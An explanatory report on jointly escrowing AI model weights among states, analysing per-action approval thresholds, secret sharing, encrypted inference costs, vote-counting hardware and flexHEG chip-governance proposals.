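# Different quorum thresholds for different actions on escrowed AI weights

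## What is an escrow of AI weights, and what would its members vote on?

In an escrow of AI weights, several states hold one AI model in joint custody, so that none of them can use it alone or cut off the others' access. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines an ordinary escrow as an independent third party that holds assets on behalf of two or more contracting parties. In a weight escrow, the parties are themselves the custodians and decide by vote. They might vote to hand over the model, let someone run it, change the access controls, destroy it or admit a new member. It is an open question whether all of these actions should require the same number of approvals.

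As far as public evidence shows, no group of states runs such an escrow. Patell and Guest propose one that would hold money or AI chips instead of weights, and they class it as speculative. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research gaps, covers ways of dividing control over a model so that it runs only when all parties agree, and calls the secure-hardware version hypothetical. The evidence on thresholds therefore comes mostly from related areas, such as cryptography, shared cryptocurrency wallets and two-person rules for dangerous equipment.

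### Weights, keys and thresholds

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Weights embody the computing power, data and research that went into training, so someone who obtains them can in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) gives this as the reason to guard weights above other assets. Anyone who holds the weights can also copy the model and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards.

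Encryption lets the members guard a short key instead of this enormous file. At one byte per number, Kimi K3's weights would fill 2.8 terabytes, while a standard 256-bit encryption key fills 32 bytes. Once the weights are encrypted with a single data key, every member can keep the encrypted file in its own data centre, and a thief who copies it gets nothing usable. Control of the weights then depends on who can use the key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar scheme called model locking, in which AI chips would encrypt the weights during training and a multilateral body, possibly with several parties acting together, would control the decryption keys. The paper presents locking as a way to delay or gate deployment, not as a full safeguard.

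The members can divide the data key into n pieces, one each, such that any m pieces rebuild it and fewer than m do not. Each piece is a key share, and the rule is an m-of-n threshold. (Members may instead hold plain votes, which a tamper-resistant machine counts before it uses the key. The arithmetic is the same.)

A threshold also fixes how many members can stop an action. If an action needs m of n members, the smallest group that can block it, called the blocking group, has n − m + 1 members. In an escrow of nine states with a threshold of 5, any five states can act and any five can block. With a threshold of 8, misuse requires eight states, but any two can block a rightful use. With a threshold of 9, every state has a veto. The threshold and the size of the blocking group always add up to n + 1, so requiring one more state for misuse means that one fewer is needed for obstruction.

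A vote can fail even if no state is deliberately obstructing it. Suppose each of the nine states independently has a one in ten chance of being unable or unwilling to approve on a given day. A vote that needs 5 approvals then fails about once in 1,100 attempts, one that needs 7 about once in 19, and one that needs 8 more than once in five. These figures are only an illustration, because real states are not independent and allies tend to refuse together. But raising the threshold can never make approval easier, however the states are allied.

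*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar judgement about an escrow that holds the identities of the people behind AI agents in China. It finds that threshold control resists abuse better than control by the state alone, but that legitimate requests fail when too few keyholders are available, and that managing, rotating and recovering keys across institutions is burdensome. It also cautions that if one authority appoints all the keyholders, their independence depends on institutions rather than mathematics. The same caution applies to weights. If nine governments each hold a share but all defer to one ally, there are in practice fewer than nine independent keyholders.

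### Why states might want an escrow

Most states use the leading AI models through services run by foreign companies, and an episode in June 2026 showed how quickly they can lose access. On 9 June the US developer Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect at once. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

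According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the government used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement under US export rules. The government feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass it had seen exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

The government partly reversed the cut-off on 26 June, when it allowed Mythos 5 to return to a selected group of US organisations. Bove (2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 among domestic and international partners. Rasser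 (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days in which both models were unavailable worldwide, which is correct for Fable 5, but the selected US organisations regained Mythos 5 sooner.

The order's political effect has outlasted it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held five days after the letter, reports that foreign reaction centred more on an American "kill switch" than on the dangers of the models, and that many doubt US assurances of access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that Washington can cut allies off from a frontier model overnight. In October, Reiners (2026) still listed the brief shutoff among the reasons Europe wants its own AI, in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*. However, Woodward and Rogoyski find that no country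 outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

They recommend openly released models as one hedge, because no foreign government can switch off weights that a state already holds. But open models can be less capable than closed ones. In a joint British and American government test in July 2026, the open model Kimi K3 achieved the most severe kind of software exploit on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged about twenty. A state that wants assured use of a closed model needs the agreement of its developer, and probably of the developer's government.

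An escrow is one form that agreement could take. Members would share control of access instead of relying on a promise of it. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, argues for a multinational partnership on similar grounds, because members would be sure of access to the partnership's own models and would have a say in how it controls them. However, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which sketches a joint project among US allies, expects some participants to want the trained weights themselves, not just access, partly because running the model at several sites would be faster and more efficient.

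In the June episode, an escrow would have helped only states that already had a stake in deposited weights, and only if those weights were on machines that an order to the developer couldn't reach. Depositing a US model this way would probably require US consent. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that a 2025 rule placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, and that its withdrawal a few months later left the underlying legal authority intact. A newer US framework for AI models was still unpublished in October 2026, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments. A deposit also covers only one version of one model, and the developer could decline to deposit the next.

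### Release, inference, re-keying, destruction and admission

Plaintext release gives the decrypted weights to one member or all of them. A recipient can then use the model's full capabilities without the escrow. The other members permanently lose their say over that copy, because a state cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a file. A state that receives the weights can also supply them to anyone it chooses. Few emergencies call for plaintext release, since a member in a hurry usually needs only the model's answers, which it can get without the weights. An exception would be a member about to lose its connection to the machines that run the model.

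An inference grant is permission to send the model requests and receive its outputs while the weights stay in escrow. A grant can name the user, the period and the volume of use. The members can let it lapse, but they cannot recall outputs the user has already received. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and a state that obtained a working exploit from such a model would keep it after the grant ran out. Some requests may also be urgent, since a state under cyberattack may need the model within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when access stopped in June, businesses that had built the models into their production work stopped mid-task. For members that rely on the model every day, a slow vote on renewal would feel much like a cut-off.

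Re-keying replaces the data key or the shares of it. In the simplest case, the same members receive new shares under the same threshold, which improves security without giving anyone more power. If the new shares go to different holders, or fewer of them suffice, whoever holds them gains power over the model. The members can reverse this by re-keying again, as long as enough of the new holders cooperate. Re-keying cannot undo a leak. If a thief has both the old key and a copy of the file it encrypted, a new key protects only later copies. Re-keying is therefore urgent when someone suspects a theft, and routine when an official who guarded a share retires.

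Members can destroy the escrow by erasing the key and every share of it, which makes all the encrypted copies unreadable, including any the members cannot find. This most benefits members that fear the model or have a comparable one of their own, while those that depended on the escrow lose their access. The erasure is permanent, but the model might be replaceable. The developer may have kept the original, and if not, a new model could be trained, though Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that training programmes for the 2026 frontier cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Weights that have escaped, by contrast, cannot be recovered at any price. Destruction becomes urgent when a hostile force is about to seize a site. Patell and Guest imagine a comparable case in which a country hosting foreign-owned chips might destroy them as soon as it noticed that their owner had attacked another state.

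Admission gives a new member a vote and normally a key share, and each existing member's vote then counts for a little less. The members could later expel the newcomer, but they would have to replace the key shares and could not take back anything it had learned or received. Admission is seldom urgent, so negotiations can take months without harming the model or its users.

### Suspension, removal and rule change

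An escrow would eventually need some actions beyond those five. One is suspension, which stops all use of the model for a time but leaves the weights intact. It gives the members time to investigate a suspected theft or a dangerous capability, and it is the action most likely to be needed within minutes. Lifting a suspension reverses everything except the harm already done to users, which grows each day the suspension lasts. The June order was in effect a suspension decided by one government, and fear of such orders is a reason to want an escrow.

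Removing a member takes away its vote and requires re-keying to make its share useless. Each remaining member's vote then counts for more, and the removed state may lose a model it depends on. The others can readmit it later, but they are unlikely to trust it as they did before. Removal could become urgent if a member's government falls in a coup or goes to war with another member. The members must also decide whether to change the threshold, because a rule requiring eight approvals from nine states would require unanimity among the remaining eight.

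A rule change is any change to the thresholds or the code that enforces them. It benefits whichever coalition can meet the new rules more easily. Whether members can undo a rule change depends on its content. For example, if a majority votes to require unanimity for all later changes, a single state can then block repeal of that rule. Even a routine-looking software update can be a rule change. An update that fixes a security flaw in the enforcing machine may be urgent, but it could also change how the machine counts votes, so members who approve it have to trust all of its code.

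### A draft schedule for nine states

In a hypothetical escrow, nine states have one vote each, and the founders circulate a first draft of how many approvals each action needs. The figures are invented, but they follow a common intuition that an action should need more approvals the harder it is to reverse.

| Action | Approvals needed | Size of the blocking group |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext release | 8 of 9 | 2 |
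| Destruction | 7 of 9 | 3 |
| Re-keying | 6 of 9 | 4 |
| Admission of a member | 5 of 9 | 5 |
| Inference grant | 5 of 9 | 5 |

The state that proposes an action counts towards the total, and an abstention has the same effect as a refusal. The draft gives no figure for suspension, removal or rule change.

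## Can cryptography give each action its own threshold?

The draft schedule requires eight approvals to release the weights and five to run the model. If only a written agreement enforces the higher threshold, five determined states can ignore it and release the weights. The members would want a technical control that prevents five states from releasing the weights but allows eight to do so. Secret sharing, the standard way to divide control of a key, can enforce any one threshold in the schedule, but not two different thresholds over the same weights.

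### Splitting a key

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, based a sharing scheme on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and m points determine a curve of degree m − 1. A dealer draws a random curve whose height at x = 0 is the secret and gives each member the curve's height at one other point. Any m members can then work out the curve and read off the secret.

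For example, three members could share the secret 7 with a threshold of 2. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 is kept. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line q(x) = 7 + 3x. The first member receives 10, from q(1) = 10. The second receives 2, the remainder of q(2) = 13, and the third receives 5, the remainder of q(3) = 16.

Now the first two members combine their shares. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the line goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, so the height at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7.

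One member alone learns nothing about the secret. The first member knows that the line has height 10 at x = 1, but exactly one line through that point fits each possible secret from 0 to 10, and all eleven secrets are equally likely. More computing power doesn't help, because the share doesn't contain the answer. A real escrow would use a prime number larger than any 256-bit key, and a curve of degree 4 for a threshold of 5. Each share would be about as long as the key itself.

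Shamir recommended splitting a key into n = 2m − 1 shares, where m is the number needed to recover it. For nine members with one share each, the threshold is five. The key then survives the loss of any four shares, and a thief who steals four learns nothing about it. Members can also hold different numbers of shares. In Shamir's example, a company president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, and any three shares suffice. Whoever splits the key sees all of it, but in a weight escrow that can be the developer making the deposit, who already has the weights.

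### One key, one threshold

Suppose the founders split the data key 5-of-9, the schedule's threshold for inference. When five states vote to run the model, they combine their shares to rebuild the data key, which decrypts the weights. Nothing about the key limits them to inference. The same five can copy the weights, pass them to a sixth state, or deal new shares to whichever holders they like, so the split does not enforce the schedule's threshold of 8 for plaintext release.

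An action's effective threshold is the size of the smallest coalition that can carry it out through any sequence of permitted steps. Any group that can rebuild the key can do everything the key allows, so the effective threshold for release cannot exceed the lowest threshold for any action that involves rebuilding the key.

The founders could split the key 8-of-9 instead. That makes release as hard as they intended, but it makes every inference grant equally hard, and any two states can block both. Destruction doesn't need the key. The escrow is destroyed once fewer than m shares remain, so n − m + 1 members can destroy it by erasing their shares, and the same number can block a release. A higher threshold for release therefore makes destruction easier.

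| Action | Draft schedule | Smallest group able to act, key split 5-of-9 | Smallest group able to act, key split 8-of-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext release | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Destruction | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Re-keying | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Admission of a member | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Inference grant | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The destruction figures are correct only if nobody has already rebuilt the key and kept a copy. Neither split reproduces the draft, nor does any other choice of m.

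### Separate keys for separate actions

An obvious remedy is to create a separate key for each action and give each key its own threshold. Managing the extra keys is not an obstacle. Simmons worked on this at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, with military command and multinational treaties in mind. *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* considers a missile battery whose missiles have different launch codes. The officers cannot memorise a private piece for each code, so Simmons wanted the same pieces to recover several secrets. In another case, a commander lets any two of twelve officers launch by sending the battery one further piece, and can later withdraw that authority.

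But these arrangements depend on a mechanism in the missile that recognises a code, performs one action and, after a recall, stops responding to the old code. An encrypted file has no such mechanism, so a key that decrypts the weights for inference also makes them available for any other use, and anyone who has decrypted them once can keep a copy.

Separate keys work when the actions concern different data. The founders could deposit a smaller, weaker version of the model under a 5-of-9 key and the full version under an 8-of-9 key. Five states could then decrypt the weaker version's weights but would be no closer to obtaining the full version's. Encrypting two copies of the same weights under different keys achieves nothing, since a coalition would decrypt the copy with the lower threshold.

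The members might also want a rule that depends on who the approvers are. A plain threshold cannot require, for example, five states with at least two from each of two rival blocs. Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed in 1987 that a dealer can enforce any list of qualified groups, as long as adding a member never disqualifies a group. *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Benaloh and Leichter, 1990) gives a simpler method. It considers a secret that A and B can open together, or C and D together, but no other pair. Weighted thresholds cannot express this, because if A and B together reach the threshold, and C and D do too, then the heavier members of the two pairs will also reach it together.

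In their method, the rule is a formula of ANDs and ORs. At an OR, the dealer gives both sides the same value. At an AND, the dealer gives the two sides random numbers that add up to the value. In the example, A and B each receive one of two numbers that sum to the secret, and C and D each receive one of a different pair with the same sum.

Complicated rules need longer shares. *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling* (Williamson, 2026) constructs rules for which this is provably unavoidable. With nine members, the shares under such a rule must total at least 15 times the length of the secret, compared with 9 times under Shamir's scheme, and one member's share must be at least twice as long as the secret. This hardly matters for a 32-byte key. Even the crudest method, which splits the key separately for every group that needs all its members to qualify, gives each of nine members at most 70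 pieces, or about 2.2 kilobytes.

So an escrow could feasibly use almost any rule about who may rebuild the key, but this method cannot restrict what they do with the key afterwards.

### Running the model without decrypting it

Secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption let members run a model without rebuilding the key. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists both as possible foundations for shared control of a model.

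In multi-party computation, the members hold shares of the weights themselves. To add two hidden numbers, each member adds its own shares of them, but to multiply them, the members must exchange messages. The members then combine their shares of the answer. If everyone follows the protocol, nobody sees the weights.

However, nothing forces a coalition to follow the protocol. In the classic protocols built on Shamir's scheme, inference takes more states than release. If any five of nine states can combine their shares to rebuild the weights, each shared number is hidden in a curve of degree 4. Multiplying two shared numbers produces a curve of degree 8, which takes all nine shares to recover. Five states therefore could not run the model through the protocol, but they could pool their shares and rebuild the weights. Other protocols need fewer states for inference, but in all the standard ones,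 any group that can finish the computation without outsiders also holds enough shares to rebuild the weights.

*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic et al., 2018) gives each party a different part of the network, which adds almost no computation. This protects the model only to the extent that the missing part is hard to retrain, and a state with enough chips might manage to retrain it. A split model also still has just one threshold, because running it and reading it both require every part.

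Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so a host could run the encrypted model and get an encrypted answer, which the members would then decrypt together. *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2019) describes such a system. Several model owners hold shares of one secret key. The host sends each owner part of the encrypted result, and each owner returns a contribution masked with random noise. The client needs both these contributions and its own key to decrypt the answer.

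A threshold version would need only five of the nine owners to decrypt an answer. But the same key also decrypts the weights, so any five owners who can approve an answer can also read the model. Honest owners could refuse to decrypt anything except a genuine answer, but they would have to check how the host produced each ciphertext, because encrypted answers and encrypted weights look alike. These checks protect the owners against a cheating host, but they don't stop five owners from agreeing to decrypt the weights without the other four.

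### What encrypted inference costs

Even for an escrow that accepted a single threshold, these methods are too slow for frontier models. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model under homomorphic encryption on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip. It took 366 seconds to process a prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments). Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of that length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Those times cover only reading the prompt. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reported just under 100 seconds to write each token of the answer with a model of the same size.

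An escrow would perform worse than these figures suggest. In the systems of Fan and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, the server holds the weights unencrypted, and encryption protects only the user's prompt. An escrow would have to encrypt the weights too, so most of the computation would be multiplying encrypted numbers together. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) identifies that operation as especially computationally intensive. Kimi K3 is also 350 times the size of the model in these tests.

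Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, audited 62 systems for private inference. The largest conventional model any of them had run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. Das et al. then projected the published overheads to larger models. Without such protection, a 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds.

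| Method | Time per token, 70 billion parameters | Time per token, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties, with a dealer who prepares keys in advance | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| Three parties holding shares | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two parties, mixed homomorphic and multi-party | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption alone, one query at a time | 4 hours | 23 hours |

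At the fastest of these rates, a 500-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model would take 16 hours. That excludes the preparation, in which the dealer must deliver about 1.4 terabytes of key material. Nine mutually suspicious states would also have to agree on a dealer. Adding parties increases the time further. In tests on a small network, *Federated Inference* (2026) measured a rise from 0.47 to 1.81 seconds when the number of parties went from two to four, excluding network delay. Most of the audited systems also assume that every party follows the protocol, which rival governments may well not do.

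Encrypted inference is getting faster, but it is hard to tell how quickly. The drop from 366 to 94.5 seconds in two months may not be a true fourfold gain, because Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems allowed a direct comparison. Faster encrypted inference would make an escrow more usable, but it would not separate inference from release, because whoever can decrypt the answers could still decrypt the weights.

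### Functional encryption

In theory, functional encryption can separate the power to run a model from the power to read its weights. The owner of a master key can issue lesser keys, each of which reveals only the result of one function of the encrypted data. A lesser key for the function "run this model on a prompt" would reveal the model's answers and nothing else about the weights.

The founders would have to issue that inference key at the outset, because if five members could issue lesser keys later, they could issue one for the function "return the weights unchanged". The founders would split the master key 8-of-9 and the inference key 5-of-9. Five states that pooled their shares would get the model's answers, but releasing the weights would still take eight. However, the inference key would never expire, and the other members could not cap its use once five states had rebuilt it.

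This approach requires too much computation to be practical for a large language model. Garg and colleagues gave the first candidate construction for arbitrary functions in 2013, and it relies on program obfuscation, which lets people run a program without understanding it. Obfuscation of this strength is impractical even for very small programs. The practical schemes handle only simple functions, such as weighted sums and quadratic formulas, while a large language model chains together billions of operations. No public system comes close to running one this way.

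### A machine that counts votes

The practical alternative is to store the key in an enforcing machine instead of giving it to the members. This machine is tamper-resistant hardware that acts only when it receives the required votes. Shamir's paper describes a similar but simpler device for signing company cheques. It accepts the cards of any three executives, rebuilds the signature key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key, so no executive ever sees it. An escrow's machine would also store a list of actions with a threshold for each.

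Each member has a signing key, and the machine stores the public keys that verify the signatures. Suppose one state wants to use the model for 30 days. It writes a proposal that lists the action, the user, the volume of use, the end date and a serial number. Members that agree sign that exact text. The machine verifies the signatures, counts how many different members signed and looks up the threshold for an inference grant, which is 5. Once 5 members have signed, the machine loads the weights into protected memory and starts answering the state's requests.

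The machine will not count those five signatures towards any other action, such as release, because the members signed a text about inference. The serial number stops the state from submitting them again when the grant runs out. For a release, the machine requires eight signatures on a different text, and then encrypts the data key so that only the named recipient can read it. Every row of the draft schedule becomes an entry in a program, and the founders can add suspension or removal without new cryptography.

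This approach is also fast. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which running a workload inside protected hardware adds less than 7 percent overhead.

The members still need evidence that the machine runs the program they agreed on. The usual method is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which code it is running. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip. At start-up, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the code it has loaded. A member sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the fingerprint and the number together so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new. The member then compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has inspected.

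Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider such hardware for a related problem, in which countries test each other's models. They think it could restrict a machine to code that both sides have approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other, but they warn that existing AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* adds that it was still unclear in 2024 how to attest a machine whose parts sit in separate places, which matters because large models run across many chips. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked protected hardware for running AI fourth in importance among tasks still to be done, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

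### Who the members now have to trust

With key shares, the threshold is mathematical, so a group one share short gets nothing. If a machine enforces the threshold instead, it is a number in a program, and anyone who defeats the machine can bypass it. Five states that did so wouldn't need the other three votes for release, and a single state that did so wouldn't need any other state's vote.

The manufacturer is the first party the members have to trust. It knows or can replace the keys behind attestation, so it could certify a machine that runs different code, or its government could order it to. This dependency is awkward for states that set up an escrow because they feared a foreign government's orders to a company.

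The state that hosts the machine also has physical access to it, which is the best position from which to attack the hardware. It can suspend the escrow without a vote by cutting the electricity or the network connection. It can also withhold messages, so that a vote to revoke a grant never reaches the machine. If the machine keeps its records on ordinary disks, the host may be able to restore an old copy and make an expired grant valid again. Placing machines in several countries makes it harder for one host to cut off the rest, but each extra machine that holds the whole key adds another place where the key could be stolen.

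Anyone with the power to update the escrow's code can change every other rule it enforces. If five members can approve an update, they can approve one that lowers the release threshold to five, and the schedule's requirement of eight again has no effect. Chip manufacturers also sign their own updates to the software that runs underneath the escrow's program. The members could have the machine withhold the key from any version of that software they have not approved, and require at least as many signatures for approval as for release. Urgent security fixes would then have to wait for at least eight signatures.

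Benaloh and Leichter's method can reduce this reliance on the machine. The dealer can split the data key into two random numbers that add up to it, put one in the machine, and share the other among the members 5-of-9. Separately, the dealer shares the data key itself 8-of-9. The machine and any five members can then recover the weights, and any eight members can recover them without the machine, for example if a fire destroys it. Five members who pool their shares cannot recover the weights alone, because they lack the machine's number. A thief who breaks into an idle machine cannot recover them either. Each member needs to guard only two short numbers and a signing key.

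This design reproduces the schedule's figures for inference and release, and the threshold of 8 no longer depends on the machine alone. But the complete weights are still in the machine's memory while the model runs, and a successful attack would expose them. The recovery shares also complicate destruction. If seven members vote to destroy the escrow and the machine erases its number, any eight members who kept their recovery shares can still decrypt the weights, so at least two members must erase their shares as well.

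### Refreshing shares and passing them on

Shares that never change become less safe over time. A spy service that steals one share every two years will have five within a decade. Ostrovsky and Yung described this kind of attacker in 1991, and in 1995 Herzberg and colleagues published a method of refreshing shares so that the attacker has to start again.

In the earlier example, the members held 10, 2 and 5, and the secret was 7. To refresh their shares, they add a random line with height 0 at x = 0, say 4x. Its heights at the three points are 4, 8 and 1 modulo 11, so the new shares are 3, 10 and 6. These lie on the line 7 + 7x, so the secret is still 7. A thief who stole the first member's share before the refresh (10) and the second member's share after it (also 10) would calculate a secret of 10 instead of 7. In the full method, every member contributes a random curve, so no member knows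 the total adjustment, and each can check that the others contributed properly.

Members can also pass the secret to a new committee with a new threshold without reconstructing it, as Desmedt and Jajodia showed in 1997. In the example, the secret equals twice the first member's original share minus the second's, since 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. The first two members each split their own share among the newcomers. Each newcomer doubles the piece from the first member and subtracts the piece from the second to get a valid share of the secret. If the first two members split their shares using parabolas, the new threshold is 3.

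The handover from an old committee to a new one is vulnerable. With a threshold of 5, an attacker might hold four shares in each committee, and either set would be too few to rebuild the secret on its own. CHURP, a protocol that Maram and colleagues published in 2019 for committees with changing membership, temporarily raises the number of shares needed, so that even the two sets together are not enough.

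None of these methods cancels an old share. The original 10 and 2 still give 7 after any number of refreshes. The old shares become harmless only when fewer than m of them survive, so at least n − m + 1 holders must actually erase theirs. That is five holders under a 5-of-9 split and two under 8-of-9. The old threshold determines this number, so if the members move from 5-of-9 to 8-of-9 and only four of them erase their old shares, the other five can still open the weights.

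A state cannot prove that it has erased a share, just as it cannot prove that it has erased a copy of the weights. Shamir noted that a departing executive's piece is gone only when even the executive can no longer access it. Changing the data key doesn't solve the problem, since the old key still opens the old file. For the same reason, a state that leaves the escrow can still use its old share toward opening the old file, and a coalition that controls re-keying may be able to release the weights.

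Membership changes are easier to handle with votes than with shares. When a member leaves, the machine deletes their public key from its list and ignores their signatures from then on. The machine can also replace its own number and erase the old one, which makes the old 5-of-9 shares useless even if all nine members kept them. Only the 8-of-9 recovery shares still depend on members to honestly erase their old copies, and two erasures are enough because they leave only seven old shares.

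## What have AI governance proposals said about thresholds that differ by action?

As of December 2026, no public proposal appears to set thresholds for AI weights that several states hold jointly. A machine can enforce a different threshold for each action, but the founders would still have to choose the thresholds, with little precedent to follow.

Some proposals distinguish between actions but don't set numerical thresholds for them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the allied project could let users in a participating state send requests to the model, or it could give the model itself to a licensed body in that state, which would serve users from there. These options resemble an inference grant and a release. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes model locking, under which researchers would need approval to deploy or transfer a model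 but not to train or test it. In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues suggested that keeping weights in secure hardware could support international commitments about deployment and access.

The most detailed discussion of thresholds is about AI chips, not weights. It appears in three April 2025 reports, with overlapping authors, on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). A flexHEG is a security device that makes an AI chip follow a set of rules, and the reports discuss how many states should have to sign a change to those rules.

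### How a flexHEG works

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt data, sign statements about the chip's work and block operations that break the rules. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it can permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that strong physical security could take several years to develop.

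The rules might, for example, stop a training run once it passes a limit on computing power. A device can also protect weights by encrypting a model so that only certain other flexHEG devices can decrypt it, which the proposal calls controlled deployment. A developer could then send its model to another state's data centre. That state could run the model privately but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. Because the developer could not withdraw the model, this is equivalent to an escrow making an inference grant with no end date.

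However, a flexHEG would not remove the need for an escrow. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a rule that would let a device deploy a new model only after the developer had shared it with certain other parties. They think this rule would be difficult to enforce without a trusted third party acting much like an escrow provider.

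### Fewer signatures for smaller changes

The power to change a device's rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives sample code for a device that requires several signers. The device accepts an update once a required number of different signers have validly signed it, counting signatures much as an escrow's enforcing machine would.

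They then suggest that different types of update could need different numbers of signatures. A whole-system update might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a value in a parameter file, as long as the new value stayed within a specified range. They give no figures, and the sample code checks for only one required number of signatures, k.

This distinction is practical because a device can check it. The device can confirm that an update changes only one number and that the number is within the range. It would have much more difficulty determining whether new code fixes a small bug or alters how it counts votes, so the safe course is to treat any code change as a whole-system update.

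An escrow could use the same idea for inference grants. Eight of the nine states might vote to limit every grant to 30 days and a certain volume of use, and five could then approve individual grants within those limits. Raising the limits would also take eight votes. The limits would have to be absolute, because if five states could raise a limit by 10 percent at a time, they could more than double it in eight steps.

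Petrie and Aarne also note that an update could change how the device accepts later updates, including who may sign and how many signatures each type of update needs. No other threshold can therefore be effectively higher than the one for that kind of update. The same is true of updates to an escrow's code.

### Unanimity for new rules, a majority to keep the old ones

For an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie recommend a simple configuration that requires more signatures to replace the rules than to extend them. A small group of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must all sign each new ruleset. Each ruleset expires after a fixed period, such as three months, and a device locks when its ruleset expires. If the approvers cannot all agree on a new ruleset, a smaller fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

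They favour unanimity for new rules because it prevents one group from using the rules to pursue its own political goals. But any approver can then veto a restriction, so the approver most willing to accept risk determines how strict the rules can be. Agreement also takes longer as the number of approvers grows, which is a problem if AI is developing quickly. They therefore assume a small group of approvers, in which smaller states could act together as one.

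The main alternative is to let a majority or supermajority of member states change the rules. Aarne and Petrie object that the other members could then collude against a major state. They might pass a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly in that state, either over a political dispute or to force a leading developer to share its technology. Major states would foresee this and demand enough votes to block changes alone, which would in effect make them approvers. Aarne and Petrie say this would take n − k votes, but it would take n − k + 1, the size of a blocking group.

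The draft schedule for nine states would face this objection. Releasing the weights takes 8 of 9 votes, so no state can block a release alone, not even the one whose company built the model. If two rival powers each insisted on a veto, the founders could give each of them three votes, leave the other seven states with one each, and require 11 of the 13 votes for a release. Either rival could then block a release alone, but so could any three of the other states together.

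Aarne and Petrie also see an argument for letting a supermajority overrule a single state, because this could prevent one state from becoming too powerful. States might accept such a rule if they did not know which of them it would be used against. Their acceptance is more plausible for decisions the members can reverse. A state that loses a vote on an inference grant can try to change the outcome when the grant ends, but it cannot undo a release of the weights.

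### Why the rules expire

If a chip's permission never expired, its owner could avoid stricter rules by never installing them. A command to stop would not solve this, since the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. With an expiry date, the chip locks unless the approvers renew its permission, and the owner cannot forge their signatures.

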